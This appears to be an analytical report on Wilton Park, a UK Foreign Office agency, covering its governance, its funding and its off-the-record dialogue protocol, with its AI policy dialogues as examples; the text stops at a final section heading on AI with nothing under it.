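# Wilton Park: governance, funding and off-the-record dialogue at a UK Foreign Office agency, and its influence on AI policy

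## What is Wilton Park, and who controls it?

Wilton Park is an agency of Britain's foreign ministry, the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO), that organises private discussions on international policy. Its staff of about 80 bring together diplomats, officials, soldiers, academics, business people and campaigners, most often at Wiston House, a 16th-century manor in West Sussex. In the year to March 2026 it ran 65 policy events, of which 46 were at Wiston House, 12 abroad and 7 elsewhere in the UK, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Subjects include nuclear non-proliferation, climate and the governance of artificial intelligence. The FCDO was called the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) until a merger in 2020.

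Wilton Park takes its name from an estate in Buckinghamshire where the British government held German prisoners of war. From early 1946 the government ran courses there on democracy and Germany's recent history, and leading British figures came to argue with prominent Germans about how to rebuild their country. Heinz Koeppler, a German-born Oxford historian, shaped Wilton Park and ran it for about three decades. It moved to Wiston House around 1950 and kept its old name. According to *Foreign Office*, The National Archives' catalogue entry for its records, Wilton Park widened from 1957 to include all the members of the organisation that became the OECD, and money from the Ford Foundation drew it towards transatlantic questions after 1961. The FCO made it an executive agency in 1991, and it remains one.

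### One legal body, two managements

An executive agency is managed separately from its government department but is legally part of it. The *Wilton Park Executive Agency framework document 2025* (2025), which the FCDO agreed with Wilton Park and the Treasury approved, has set the terms for Wilton Park since November 2025. Under it, Wilton Park has no legal personality separate from the FCDO, so an outside organisation that signs a contract with Wilton Park is legally dealing with the FCDO. The FCDO also has final legal and financial responsibility for the lease on Wiston House, and a right of access to all Wilton Park records and staff for any purpose.

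No Act of Parliament sets out Wilton Park's purpose, so ministers would not need to repeal one to change that purpose or close the agency. Wilton Park and the FCDO agree to follow the framework document, but it conveys no legal powers. The process for resolving disputes between them involves no court or outside arbiter. If they cannot settle a matter informally, a senior FCDO official oversees a formal process, and an FCDO director general takes over if that fails. As a last resort, the head of the department, in consultation with the Foreign Secretary, may ask a non-executive member of the FCDO's board to mediate.

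### The chain of control

The Foreign Secretary answers to Parliament for Wilton Park, appoints its chair and non-executive directors, sets its budget and approves its strategy and annual plan. A junior minister handles most of the day-to-day business. In 2025, for example, Wilton Park announced that the Foreign Secretary had appointed Felix Dane, a consultant on European affairs, to the board for three years from 1 November. A minister now also appoints the chief executive, on a three-year contract. Traditionally, the FCDO's top official, the Permanent Under-Secretary, made that choice and a minister only approved it.

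The Permanent Under-Secretary assigns a senior official, called the senior responsible officer, to manage the FCDO's relationship with Wilton Park. (The Permanent Under-Secretary's post is changing hands; the Cabinet Office's *Lindy Cameron Appointed as New Permanent Under-Secretary, Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026) announced Cameron's appointment in September.) The senior responsible officer is usually the FCDO's Strategy Director, currently Will Gelling. Gelling is the Foreign Secretary's main source of advice on Wilton Park. He also sits on its board, reviews its performance every quarter and appraises its chief executive. In 2026 he chaired the panel that assessed candidates for a seat on the board, according to the UK government's advertisement for the post, *Wilton Park, Non-Executive Director (NED)* (2026). He therefore supervises Wilton Park for the department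 while helping to direct it and to choose the outsiders who are supposed to challenge its management.

The chief executive's reporting line is a little unclear. The Treasury's template for such documents would have let the board appoint the chief executive, with the Foreign Secretary's approval, and set performance objectives. The FCDO explains in an annex that the board asked to drop this because it would have meant two sets of managers, and the board preferred to leave line management to the FCDO. Yet under the main text, the chief executive reports to the chair for daily tasks and line management, and to the Strategy Director for long-term objectives and appraisal. The board's terms of reference, which Wilton Park updated in December 2025, still list setting the chief executive's objectives as one of the board's duties. Under any interpretation, the FCDO carries out the appraisal and its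 minister decides whether to renew the contract.

Tom Cargill has been chief executive since January 2021. He is also Wilton Park's accounting officer, so he is personally answerable to Parliament for its use of public money. Because Wilton Park is an executive agency, this role lets him overrule the board, though the FCDO expects him to follow the board's advice. He should refuse to do so if the board or its chair is considering a transaction that he thinks is improper, outside the spending rules, wasteful, of doubtful feasibility or unethical. He must first let the board make its full case, then send his reasons in writing to the chair and the Permanent Under-Secretary, with a copy to the Treasury. If the responsible minister sides with the board, the minister may formally direct him to go ahead.

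These controls exist to protect public money and have little to do with which subjects Wilton Park takes up. Wilton Park reports that no minister gave it a direction in 2025/26. This is weak evidence that ministers exercise little control, because a minister who approves the annual plan and appoints both the chair and the chief executive will rarely need to give a direction.

### The board and the Advisory Council

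The framework document provides for a board made up of a chair, the chief executive, four independent non-executives and up to four more from across government. The chair is Gisela Stuart (Baroness Stuart of Edgbaston), a former Labour MP who is also First Civil Service Commissioner. By September 2026 Wilton Park's board page listed five other members: Cargill, Gelling, Dane, the infrastructure investor Julia Prescot and James Rawlingson, who chairs Citibank UK. Ruth Crowell of the London Bullion Market Association, a member throughout 2025/26, was no longer listed, which left the board one short of its four independent non-executives. The government had advertised in May for one new unpaid member, with interviews due to end by 30 September.

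The Ministry of Defence and the Department for Business and Trade each send an observer to the board, currently Clare Cameron and Philippa Makepeace. Of the four board meetings in 2025/26, the defence observer attended one, the trade observer two, and the FCDO's Strategy Director three. Wilton Park says the board advises the FCDO and ministers on the agency's management and finances. This is a more limited role than a company board has, which is consistent with the chief executive's power to overrule the board.

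The Advisory Council is a separate body, also headed by Stuart, with no decision-making power. In March 2026, its 16 members included academics, journalists, politicians and a policy director at Google. They suggest themes, contacts, partners and possible funding sources, and may offer the FCDO "advice and challenge" as necessary. The board and the FCDO jointly agree who joins.

### Is it independent?

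Wilton Park's leaders often describe it as independent. In the annual report, Stuart says the agency's independence lets it convene conversations that governments alone could not host, and the report describes the agency as "operating within government while maintaining independence". Gelling told candidates for the board that Wilton Park is "both of government and independent from it". These statements don't establish in what respects the agency is independent.

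The UK government's *Tailored Review of Wilton Park* (2018) gives the fullest account. It is an internal view, written by a small team of FCO staff from outside the directorate that then oversaw the agency. The review argues that Wilton Park "is a part of the FCO but is apart from it", and that it needs both the connection and the distance. According to the review, the connection makes Wilton Park credible abroad and brings senior people to its events, and foreign governments also trust it because security-cleared civil servants run it. The distance lets it hold discreet meetings that participants accept as neutral. The FCO has the authority to determine the agency's "area of focus", so the independence the review describes is limited to how Wilton Park delivers the dialogues. It may do this as it sees fit, relying on the programme directors who design and moderate them.

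The same reviewers considered three other legal forms, each of which would have put more distance between Wilton Park and the ministry:

| Legal form | What would change | Why the reviewers rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-departmental public body | Wilton Park would become a legally separate body | It might lose the standing that the FCO link brings, and would have to take on finance and personnel work at a cost out of proportion to its size |
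| Trading fund | It could meet its costs from its receipts without detailed advance approval by Parliament | It would lose automatic core funding and probably hold more commercial events and fewer dialogues; government guidance already ruled out new funds of this kind |
| Charity | It could manage its budget outside the government's annual cycle | It would have to rebuild its aims and finances around exclusively charitable purposes, and would leave the FCO altogether |

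They conceded that a change might help with money, since agencies have tight budget rules. They closed by arguing that outside the public sector, Wilton Park's scope and mandate would no longer match the priorities of the FCO and the wider government, and the government would lose a source of soft power. This is a reasonable case for keeping an asset but an odd defence of independence, because it treats looser government control as a disadvantage.

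The 2025 framework also requires Wilton Park's senior managers to consult FCDO directorates and embassies as they develop programmes, and to propose events "closely aligned" to the government's foreign policy and to departments' priorities. The chair must ensure that the agency's policies and actions support the Foreign Secretary's wider strategic policies. The framework mentions the agency's independence only once, in an annex, where the FCDO defends Wilton Park's right to deal directly with embassies. No clause covers the freedom to choose themes, speakers or guests. Wilton Park's own statements of purpose have also shifted towards national aims. Its Strategy 2030 looks to conversations that "advance the UK's interests", and Wilton Park (2026) marked its 80th anniversary with a new mission as the UK's "key multilateral facilitator".

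It is harder to tell from outside how subjects are chosen in practice. The 2018 review of more than a hundred events held since 2015 found them closely aligned with British foreign policy. Even where the FCO was not a formal sponsor, the topic was "invariably" one of its priorities. A group of Wilton Park's own managers decided which events to take on, using a one-page sheet that matched the agency's objectives to the FCO's, so they were choosing from subjects largely set by the ministry.

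Wilton Park still has a wide choice of subjects, because foreign policy is broad and the agency's mandate in 2018 extended to the priorities of Britain's "friends and allies". The reviewers did not want it to narrow its range. They thought it should start conversations on new problems that busy policy teams had no time for, and noted that its plan for 2018/19 already included artificial intelligence, blockchain, ageing and bio-surveillance. An agency that takes up a subject before the ministry has settled its position has some influence over the agenda, whatever the terms of the framework document, although the ministry can still decline to approve its plan.

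The next review recommended closer ties to government but no change in Wilton Park's legal status. Lorraine Wilkinson, an official from the tax authority, led it from late June to mid-August 2023, according to the UK government's *Wilton Park Public Body Review 2023* (2024). The published findings, the UK government's *An Independent Review of Wilton Park* (2023), run to five pages, with 32 recommendations and no discussion of alternative legal forms. Wilkinson's team found the agency "generally well run". They said it should consider adopting the priorities of the FCDO and the wider government "wholesale" in place of its own themes, and that ministers should explicitly agree its plans. To make the lines of accountability clear, the team also asked the FCDO to review its membership of the board, on which the Strategy Director still sits three years later.

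In *HM government response to the Public Body Review of Wilton Park 2023* (2024), ministers accepted the closer alignment, with the proviso that Wilton Park would follow government priorities but keep as much independence as it needed for people to have "confidence in the Wilton Park brand". Wilton Park did not align fully, and the 2030 strategy still has seven themes of its own. But the proviso presents independence as something the brand needs, in whatever amount keeps participants coming.

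That may be a stronger protection than it sounds. If foreign officials came to think that the FCDO was steering the discussions, they would stop speaking freely, and Wilton Park would be of little use to the FCDO. In the same response, the government praised the dialogues as a "vital challenge function" to its own policy plans, which they could hardly be if the ministry scripted them. So there is good reason to believe that Wilton Park runs its discussions largely as it likes. But it does so by custom and because this suits the ministry, which could withdraw the freedom without breaking any law.

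Several decisions about Wilton Park's future are due around 2027, and the FCDO has a role in all of them. Cargill's second three-year contract began in January 2024, so it runs to January 2027. The lease on Wiston House expires in March 2027. Negotiations to stay were under way in mid-2026, and if Wilton Park moved, the FCDO's Strategy Directorate would write the business case. The framework document sets the next review of the agency's status for 2027.

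## Who pays for Wilton Park, and what does the money buy?

Wilton Park gets most of its income by charging for the dialogues it runs, and its biggest customer by far is its own ministry, the Foreign Office. In 2025/26 it took in £9.005m, about 3% less than the year before. The breakdown below comes from the accounts it published in June 2026.

| Source of income | 2025/26 (£000) | 2024/25 (£000) |
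|---|---|---|
| Core allocation from the FCDO | 500 | 500 |
| Aid money from the FCDO | 1,155 | 1,400 |
| FCDO Priorities Fund | 1,771 | – |
| Other FCDO payments for events | 1,868 | 3,215 |
| Commercial hire by the FCDO | 288 | 68 |
| Subtotal: FCDO | 5,582 | 5,183 |
| Other partners | 3,061 | 3,960 |
| Global Impact Group (membership fees) | 195 | 45 |
| Other commercial income | 167 | 136 |
| Total | 9,005 | 9,324 |

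The FCDO's five lines make up 62% of income, compared with 56% in 2024/25. The share was about 49% in 2022/23, according to figures in Wilton Park's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025). Wilton Park puts the FCDO's share at 53% (£3.927m of £7.35m) because it counts only "discretionary" income, which excludes the core allocation and the aid money. That is a fair measure of how much the ministry chooses to buy, but it understates how much the agency depends on the ministry.

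The core allocation is a general grant. Under the FCDO's framework document, Wilton Park must spend it on events that fit the ministry's strategic priorities, but may choose the events itself. The aid money is Official Development Assistance (ODA), which Wilton Park may spend only within the aid rules. In 2025/26 it used £1.155m of the £1.4m of ODA available. "Other partners" are mainly other British departments, foreign governments, international organisations, charities and companies.

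### Why Wilton Park has to sell events

The FCDO expects Wilton Park to finish each year between a 1% loss and a 3% gain, excluding non-cash costs such as depreciation. In 2025/26 it made a gain of £31,000, or 0.34%, and stayed within the range for the fourth year running. In 2018, when the limit was 1% either way, the UK government's reviewers thought it constrained the agency and suggested a higher ceiling on surpluses. The current 3% ceiling would have let Wilton Park put aside at most about £270,000 in 2025/26.

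The core allocation does little to relieve this pressure. It was £500,000 in 2017/18, when total income was about £5.9m, and £500,000 again in every year from 2022/23 to 2025/26, so inflation has steadily reduced its value. Staff cost £5.9m in 2025/26, and the allocation would pay them for about a month. Adding the aid money and the Priorities Fund still leaves the payroll about £2.5m short, and Wilton Park must also cover event costs such as interpreters and flights. It has to sell events to stay open, and one of its targets to 2026 was to "eliminate reliance on core funding".

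The agency can break even in this sense without covering all its costs. Customers pay for running the dialogues, but the taxpayer also pays for much of the upkeep of the place where most of them happen. The FCDO gives Wilton Park a separate capital budget, which was £800,000 in 2025/26. The agency spent £761,000 of it on security, the building and conference equipment. The £9.005m excludes this money and any large building project, usually one above £250,000, which has to compete with the rest of the ministry's estate for funds. Once depreciation and other non-cash items are included, Wilton Park's costs exceeded its income by £962,000.

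### The Priorities Fund

The FCDO Priorities Fund began paying for events in 2025/26. FCDO departments and embassies apply to it to fund Wilton Park events on the Foreign Secretary's priorities. In its first year it spent £1.771m of the £1.95m available and supported 27 of the 65 dialogues. That averages about £66,000 each, a little over half of what Wilton Park earns from an average dialogue, so many of the 27 were probably small or had other funders.

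In 2025, Wilton Park presented the Fund and the Global Impact Group as new ways to reduce its dependence on single sources of income. Instead, the share of revenue from non-government sources fell from 32% in 2024/25 to 24% in 2025/26, against a target of 35%. Wilton Park attributes the shortfall to the Fund, which tied its programme more closely to the FCDO's priorities.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. New government money would lower the non-government share by itself, but the percentages imply that non-government revenue also fell, from about £3m to about £2.2m. Lack of room at Wiston House is very unlikely to be the reason, since the house was occupied for only 42% of the year. Programme staff may have spent their time on FCDO proposals instead of looking for outside partners, or outside partners may have had less to spend. The accounts don't show which.

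The Fund also seems to have replaced a good deal of existing FCDO spending. Other FCDO payments for events fell by £1.347m in the same year, about three-quarters of what the Fund paid out. If the Fund simply replaced most of that money, its main effect was to shift the choice of events away from departments with their own budgets and towards a central budget tied to the Foreign Secretary's priorities.

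### What a partner buys

Wilton Park's programme directors have to find the money for a dialogue as well as design it. The job advertisement *Senior Programme Director* lists securing funding among the post's main responsibilities, along with planning work with partners that "supports UK objectives". The idea for a dialogue may come from a partner, an earlier dialogue or a participant. Wilton Park then quotes the partners a price based on its full costs, and a written agreement records what they will contribute. They usually pay after the event. A partner that cancels must pay for the time Wilton Park's staff have already spent.

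This process was looser in 2018, when UK government reviewers recommended that Wilton Park "consistently apply" its policy of signing contracts with all paying partners, and that the ministry remind its directorates every year of what they owed.

The partner most clearly influences the subject, because it is paying for a dialogue on a particular question. It also helps design the dialogue. Wilton Park describes this as "co-creation", and its policy staff work with partners on how to frame the discussion. The partner's influence over the guest list is less clear. Under the framework document, British embassies help to find speakers and participants where appropriate, but the document sets out no such role for outside partners. A foundation that pays for a meeting on its own field probably suggests people to invite, but there is no published rule on how much weight its suggestions carry.

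Some partners, which Wilton Park calls intellectual partners, pay nothing. An organisation with expertise or standing can therefore help to shape a dialogue without funding it, provided that someone else does. In 2025/26 the intellectual partners included the World Bank, UN Women, the US Department of Defense and China's Development Research Centre. The partners that paid included the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust, the consultancy McKinsey, two NATO commands, several Nordic and Baltic foreign ministries and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, including those from AI.

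The annual report lists these organisations but does not match them to events or give the amount each one paid. It gives only an average of £121,000 of revenue per dialogue, or roughly £2,400 per participant. Individual costs occasionally appear elsewhere. A Wilton Park procurement notice records a £43,010 contract with a hotel in Franschhoek, South Africa, for four days in December 2025. The date and country fit its dialogue on nuclear power in Africa, but the price it charged that dialogue's funders remains unknown. When a dialogue has two or three named partners, an outsider usually can't tell whether one of them paid for nearly all of it.

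### Meta and Google

Two large AI developers have standing ties to Wilton Park. Meta, the owner of Facebook, belongs to the Global Impact Group, a membership scheme that began in January 2025. Members pay an annual fee and join discussions with officials and civil society groups throughout the year. Wilton Park describes the group in its accounts as a scheme for businesses "to input into policy discussion", in line with the Foreign Secretary's agenda on growth and openness. The 32 members listed for 2025/26 also include BP, HSBC, the arms manufacturers BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin, two universities, and techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology industry.

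The accounts do not list the membership fee. The £195,000 of membership income averages about £6,000 per member, though larger companies may pay more and some members may have joined partway through the year. At any likely fee, Meta's subscription is a tiny fraction of Wilton Park's income, so Wilton Park would have no reason to fear losing it. The subscription buys Meta regular access to officials at a price that a company of its size would not notice but a small charity might.

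Google's tie to Wilton Park is through Gail Kent, its global affairs and public policy director, who sits on the Advisory Council. The council can suggest themes but has no vote on the programme. Google is not listed as a partner or a Global Impact Group member for 2025/26, although Wilton Park held a dialogue with it in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are not on either list. The lists may be incomplete, because Wilton Park withholds details of some events when the partners are sensitive.

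The British government is much more involved in this field than any company. Wilton Park lists the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads the government's AI policy, among the other government departments it did the most business with in 2025/26.

### Do the payers set the agenda?

Because Wilton Park has many funders, it is somewhat less likely to have to drop a subject when a minister loses interest. The Swiss and Finnish foreign ministries, for example, have worked with it on human rights for over two decades, and their annual dialogue has outlasted many British foreign secretaries. Having many funders also limits what any one outsider can demand. The FCDO is the only customer that Wilton Park identifies as supplying more than a tenth of its income, so Wilton Park could probably replace the money if a company withdrew.

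But a subject that nobody will pay for has little chance of getting a dialogue. The core allocation is the only sizeable sum that Wilton Park can spend largely at its own discretion. It would cover about four dialogues at the average revenue for each, and even those must fit the FCDO's priorities. Every other dialogue needs a funder with an interest in the question. The people best placed to say that a problem is being neglected often don't have £121,000 to spend on discussing it. Intellectual partners can bring such a problem to Wilton Park, but they can't pay for the dialogue.

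The second argument is more convincing about how subjects get chosen than as a warning about companies. Wilton Park itself says that FCDO money pulled its programme towards FCDO priorities in 2025/26. Total fees from the Global Impact Group are only 2% of income, and a company that wants to commission a dialogue must still persuade an agency whose staff are supposed to serve British objectives. The FCDO is the funder with real power over the agenda, since it also approves the plan and sets the budget. Having a wide range of funders offsets that power only while the others provide a substantial share of the money, and their share shrank in 2025/26.

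Wilton Park's performance indicators to 2030 include making more use of the Priorities Fund and raising more from companies and foundations. It treats FCDO income as a sign of its relevance to the ministry, so a rise in the FCDO's share of its income can count as a success by one measure and a failure by another.

### The settlement and the lease

The government's latest spending review gave Wilton Park more certainty about its funding. For each of the three years from 2026/27, it can count on a £500,000 core allocation, up to £1.4m of aid money and £1.95m from the Priorities Fund. That is up to £3.85m a year, or nearly two-fifths of the £9.999m it plans to raise in 2026/27. The amounts are the same each year, so rising costs will reduce what they can buy.

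Wilton Park still has to earn the other £6.1m, about 10% more than it earned outside those three sources in 2025/26. It will have to earn even more if it again fails to use the aid money and the Fund in full. Most partners commission one event at a time, so bookings can fall short, as they did in the first half of 2025/26. New priorities and late budgets after the change of government kept departments from booking, and by the midpoint of the year Wilton Park had held ten fewer events than in the same period of 2024/25. A busy final quarter and tight cost control made up for the slow start. Wilton Park has raised its prices for 2026/27.

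The lease on Wiston House, which ends in March 2027, is a bigger uncertainty. Wilton Park rents the house from a private landlord for about £236,000 a year and earns money by hiring it out between dialogues. It reviewed possible locations with the FCDO before negotiating to stay, and the FCDO's estates directorate leads on any renewal. No decision was public by early December 2026, though the two sides may have reached one privately.

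If Wilton Park leaves the house, its lease requires it to repair any damage and return the building in a specified condition. It has set aside £1.62m for this, equal to more than half the cash it held in March 2026. A new lease might postpone that expense, depending on its terms, but the rent might be higher. Because Wilton Park has to break even, it would have to charge more for dialogues to cover any increase unless the FCDO agreed to pay more.

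## How do the off-the-record dialogues and their published reports work?

A typical Wilton Park dialogue gathers about 50 people for roughly two days of private discussion, and participants promise not to reveal who said what. Afterwards a rapporteur writes a short summary, which is usually the only account outsiders see.

### From planning to the last session

Wilton Park and its partners first agree on a subject, then on the objectives and the outcomes they want. Wilton Park then manages the invitations, and its programme director normally chairs every session, according to Wilton Park's description for prospective partners.

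The dialogue on AI and childhood of 20–22 April 2026 was fairly typical. Wilton Park's partners were the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the NSPCC, a children's charity, and the campaign group Common Sense Media supported the event. According to Wilton Park's *Childhood in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials and regulators met technology companies, charities and a group of young advocates, who designed and led the opening session.

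At Wiston House, up to 40 participants sit round a rectangular table and the rest sit along the edge of the room. There are usually no more than four 90-minute sessions a day. Two or three speakers open each session, speaking for at most ten minutes each, which leaves about an hour for discussion. Wilton Park's *Event format and guidelines* tells speakers to give a "provocative introduction" rather than recite official policy. It also discourages slides and asks everyone to speak from their own experience.

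Between the full sessions, participants split into working groups, eat together and talk informally. The house has 45 bedrooms, so most can stay the night. Over dinner, officials can privately raise ideas they would not risk raising in front of 50 people.

In 2025/26 the dialogues drew 3,239 participants from 151 countries. Wilton Park records a quarter as coming from foreign ministries, 9% from other civilian ministries, and 4% from defence ministries or armed forces. Another 16% came from universities and research institutes, 10% from business, 9% from international organisations, and 8% from campaign groups and charities. Parliamentarians, foundations and the media together made up about 5%, and 14% had no recorded sector. An average dialogue of 50 people would include about 19 government officials, eight academics and five business people.

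### The Chatham House Rule and Wilton Park's own protocol

People often assume that meetings like these run under the Chatham House Rule, which Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, created for its own discussions. Under the rule, participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or of "any other participant", so they cannot disclose who attended. An organiser can apply the rule to all or part of a meeting.

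Under Wilton Park's own protocol, all discussion is "non-attributable", and "no individual speaker or participant should be quoted" without that person's express permission. No one may reveal a participant's identity or institution "either directly or indirectly". If a speaker chooses to talk on the record, the chair announces this at the start of the session, but the discussion that follows is still unattributed.

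Wilton Park's protocol is similar to the Chatham House Rule but stricter about quotation. The Chatham House Rule lets participants repeat a remark word for word if nobody could tell who made it, while Wilton Park requires permission even for an anonymous quotation. The report on AI and childhood quotes an unnamed "young participant" at some length, so either that person agreed or the rapporteur interpreted the protocol loosely.

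Wilton Park's protocol also lacks the Chatham House Rule's plain statement that participants may use what they hear. The closest it comes is in its social media advice, where it encourages participants to share "impressions and ideas" outside the sessions. Participants are presumably free to use the substance, since the dialogues could hardly affect policy otherwise.

An older version of Wilton Park's rules, *Event format*, described discussion as "off the record", and Wilton Park's page for partners still does. "Non-attributable" is more accurate, because Chatham House treats "off the record" as stricter than its own rule, and journalists often take it to mean they can't use the material at all. The older version also limited participant lists to the people who attended. The current version omits that sentence, but its ban on revealing identities has much the same effect.

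The Ditchley Foundation, which holds similar conferences at a country house in Oxfordshire, has different confidentiality rules. The programme for its *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025) lets participants use the substance of a discussion but forbids them to tell outsiders who said what. This rule expressly covers conversations outside the formal sessions. But each conference report lists the participants, according to the foundation's *Past Events*.

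The British government used a different method at its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight roundtables and names the chair of each. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the one on losing control of advanced AI. Its summary raised the possibility of a pause in some kinds of development. The summaries attribute no point to any participant, and the government published them "not as a UK government policy document". But because Teo is named as chair, a journalist who doubted the summary could ask her about it, and she had a reason to check it.

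### What happens to a candid remark

Suppose an official from a European foreign ministry tells a Wilton Park session that her government is wrong to oppose binding rules for AI developers. An academic who hears her can write that some officials privately doubt the case against binding rules. He cannot name her or her ministry, and he should leave out her country if that would identify her. He also needs her permission to quote her.

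The protocol makes no exception for officials reporting home, so a participant's colleague from the same government is under the same obligation. It also sets out no penalty, and if the colleague tells their minister what the participant said, Wilton Park will probably never find out. The protection depends on people valuing their reputation for discretion and wanting to be invited again.

The rapporteur may write that "some participants" questioned the resistance to binding rules, or may leave the point out. Even "a European official" would identify the speaker if only one attended.

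The FCDO can learn more than the public. Under the framework document, Wilton Park's senior managers must tell the FCDO's directorates, its embassies and other departments about the results of a dialogue and who attended. So the FCDO may learn that she was there and that someone raised doubts about her government's position. The protocol should stop Wilton Park's staff from attributing the doubts to her. British embassies can also ask for details from Wilton Park's database of past participants, and might use them to get to know her better.

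The FCDO's right of access to Wilton Park's records and staff goes further, because it has no exception for notes of a confidential session. The ministry could ask for notes that record a participant's name beside her remark. It would probably not ask, because it needs participants to trust Wilton Park, but the guidelines they receive do not mention its access. FCDO officials may well attend the session and hear the remarks themselves.

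### Freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to request recorded information from a British public authority. The Act covers Wilton Park as part of the FCDO, and whichever of the two receives a request must consult the other before releasing anything that affects it. Wilton Park makes no audio recording unless participants agree in advance, so the records are likely to be limited to participant lists, short biographies, speakers' synopses and any notes that staff have kept.

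In January 2014 someone asked the Foreign Office for the names of invitees and attendees at a Wilton Park conference on the future of Europe. The government had counted the conference as public engagement for its review of the EU's powers. In the FCO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 Request Ref* (2014), an official pointed to the programme, whose main speakers had agreed to be named, but withheld the list of attendees. The official quoted the Wilton Park protocol and relied on the exemptions for information given in confidence (section 41) and personal data (section 40). The official treated both exemptions as absolute, so the ministry did not weigh the public interest in disclosure, and said the ministry had no complete list of the people invited.

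Section 41 protects information less reliably than that reply implies. It applies only to information that the authority "obtained" from someone else, according to *How do you apply section 41*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's information regulator. A guest list that Wilton Park drew up itself may not qualify, even if each guest replied in confidence. A note of the European official's remark is more likely to qualify. The ICO's *Information provided in confidence (section 41)* (2017) gives the example of minutes that record a contractor's views at a meeting. If an FCDO official had made the remark, the ministry would probably have to rely on another exemption, since it would not have obtained the information from an outsider.

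Several other exemptions could apply. Section 27 protects international relations, section 35 the making of government policy, section 36 the free and frank exchange of views, and section 43 commercial interests. The authority generally has to weigh the public interest when applying these exemptions. When someone asked about a minister's meeting with the bank HSBC, the FCDO withheld material under sections 27, 35, 40 and 43, according to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024).

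Two recent rulings suggest that a general appeal to candour may not be enough to justify withholding information. In *Edward Williams v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal allowed an appeal over briefing notes for David Cameron's 2013 visit to China, though it let the FCDO withhold some material under section 27. Solicitors Journal's *Williams v FCDO* reported that the FCDO's argument that disclosure would have a "chilling effect" failed because it was not specific enough. In *Cabinet Office v ICO (GIA)* (2025), the Upper Tribunal accepted that section 36 applied but still ordered disclosure, with all but three names removed.

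Neither case involved Wilton Park, whose explicit promise to participants would strengthen its position. But a tribunal could order the release of notes with the names blacked out, which would not break that promise. The European official's name is therefore better protected from disclosure than what she said, unless her remark alone would identify her.

### What a report can and cannot tell a reader

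Under Wilton Park's guidelines, a report summarises "the key conclusions and policy recommendations" and does not attribute views to individuals. The report on AI and childhood came out in July 2026, about three months after the dialogue, under the name of its rapporteur, Alison Dunn.

A standard notice at the end of Wilton Park reports describes them as "rapporteurs' personal interpretations of the proceedings". They are not the policy of Wilton Park, the FCDO or the British government, and do not necessarily represent the rapporteur's own views. The web version (Dunn, 2026, *Next Steps*) extends the disclaimer to "any participating governments". Nobody is therefore committed to the recommendations in a report. A campaigner who writes that "Wilton Park recommends" a policy is wrong, and usually can't prove that the participants recommended it either.

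The report on AI and childhood shows how much detail the published reports leave out. In the main text, "some participants" argued for binding and urgent regulation, while others warned that this could stifle innovation and drive companies abroad. The list of suggested actions that follows includes "Implement binding and urgent regulation on AI", without mentioning these concerns. A reader can't tell how many people held each view, whether the companies opposed binding rules, or whether the government officials in the room expressed a view.

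Claims of agreement are just as hard to check. In May 2026, Wilton Park held a dialogue with Google and the FCDO on how governments in emerging economies use AI. Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026) describes the participants by region and type of organisation. In *Conclusion*, the rapporteur, Persons (2026), writes that they "converged around three priority workstreams", but does not explain how he established this or whether anyone dissented. He credits a Wilton Park employee and a Google employee as collaborators, which is useful to know, but does not say what the Google employee changed. He also discloses that AI tools drafted some of the text.

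Wilton Park does not publish the titles or details of some dialogues. Its schedule for 2025/26 lists 59 of its 65 dialogues, and it says it left some out because they were closed or "offline" events. It uses these terms for meetings that are by invitation only, or where the participants, partners or themes need "extra sensitivity", including some on security and diplomacy. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the six unlisted dialogues concerned AI.

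### Is the secrecy justified?

Diplomats call unofficial meetings between officials and outsiders "track 1.5", and meetings among outsiders alone "track two". Both depend on privacy. An official speaking in public has to defend her government's position, and if she changes her mind it looks like a concession. In private she can admit a weakness, or ask what the other side would accept, without committing anyone. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist, built his workshops for Israelis and Palestinians on this principle from the 1970s, with no audience and no published record of who said what.

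Research on informal diplomacy relies heavily on case studies and organisers' own accounts, so it is hard to isolate the effect of privacy. The US Federal Reserve provides a cleaner test because in 1993 it agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after a delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found more conformity, but newer members seemed to prepare better. The result supports the view that people dissent less when others can trace their dissent to them, although central bankers who meet regularly to vote are quite unlike Wilton Park's guests.

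Wilton Park's own evidence is weaker. In its 2025/26 surveys, 89% of respondents agreed that their dialogue had "fostered intimate, frank and open exchanges", up from 84% the year before. The protocol probably contributed to this, but the small groups, the chairing and two days in a country house may matter just as much, and the surveys don't compare the dialogues with on-the-record meetings.

The main objection is that outsiders cannot hold participants to what they said. A company could support regulation in public and argue against it at Wiston House, and the officials who heard both versions could not expose the difference. Inviting only selected people makes this worse, because those left out cannot answer arguments they never heard. Young people at the April 2026 dialogue complained that organisers often invite the same individuals, which narrows the range of views.

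Anonymity also makes agreement less useful to the participants. Kelman wrote about the difficulty of "re-entry", when people whose views have shifted go home to colleagues whose views haven't. An official may return from Wiston House persuaded that other governments would accept binding AI rules, but she can't tell her minister which governments unless their representatives give permission, so the minister has good reason to discount what she says.

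The need for candour is a good reason to conceal who said what, but a much weaker reason to conceal who attended. Some people would be in danger if their presence became known, and others would stay away, but Wilton Park could leave them off a published list or hold a closed event. Ditchley publishes its attendance lists and still attracted people to a conference on AI and national security. Candour also doesn't require a rapporteur to leave out disagreement. The rapporteur's task at that Ditchley conference included identifying points of disagreement, and participants could respond before they left. A Wilton Park rapporteur could do the same, and add roughly how many people objected, without identifying any of them.

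## What has Wilton Park done on AI, and is there evidence that it changed policy?

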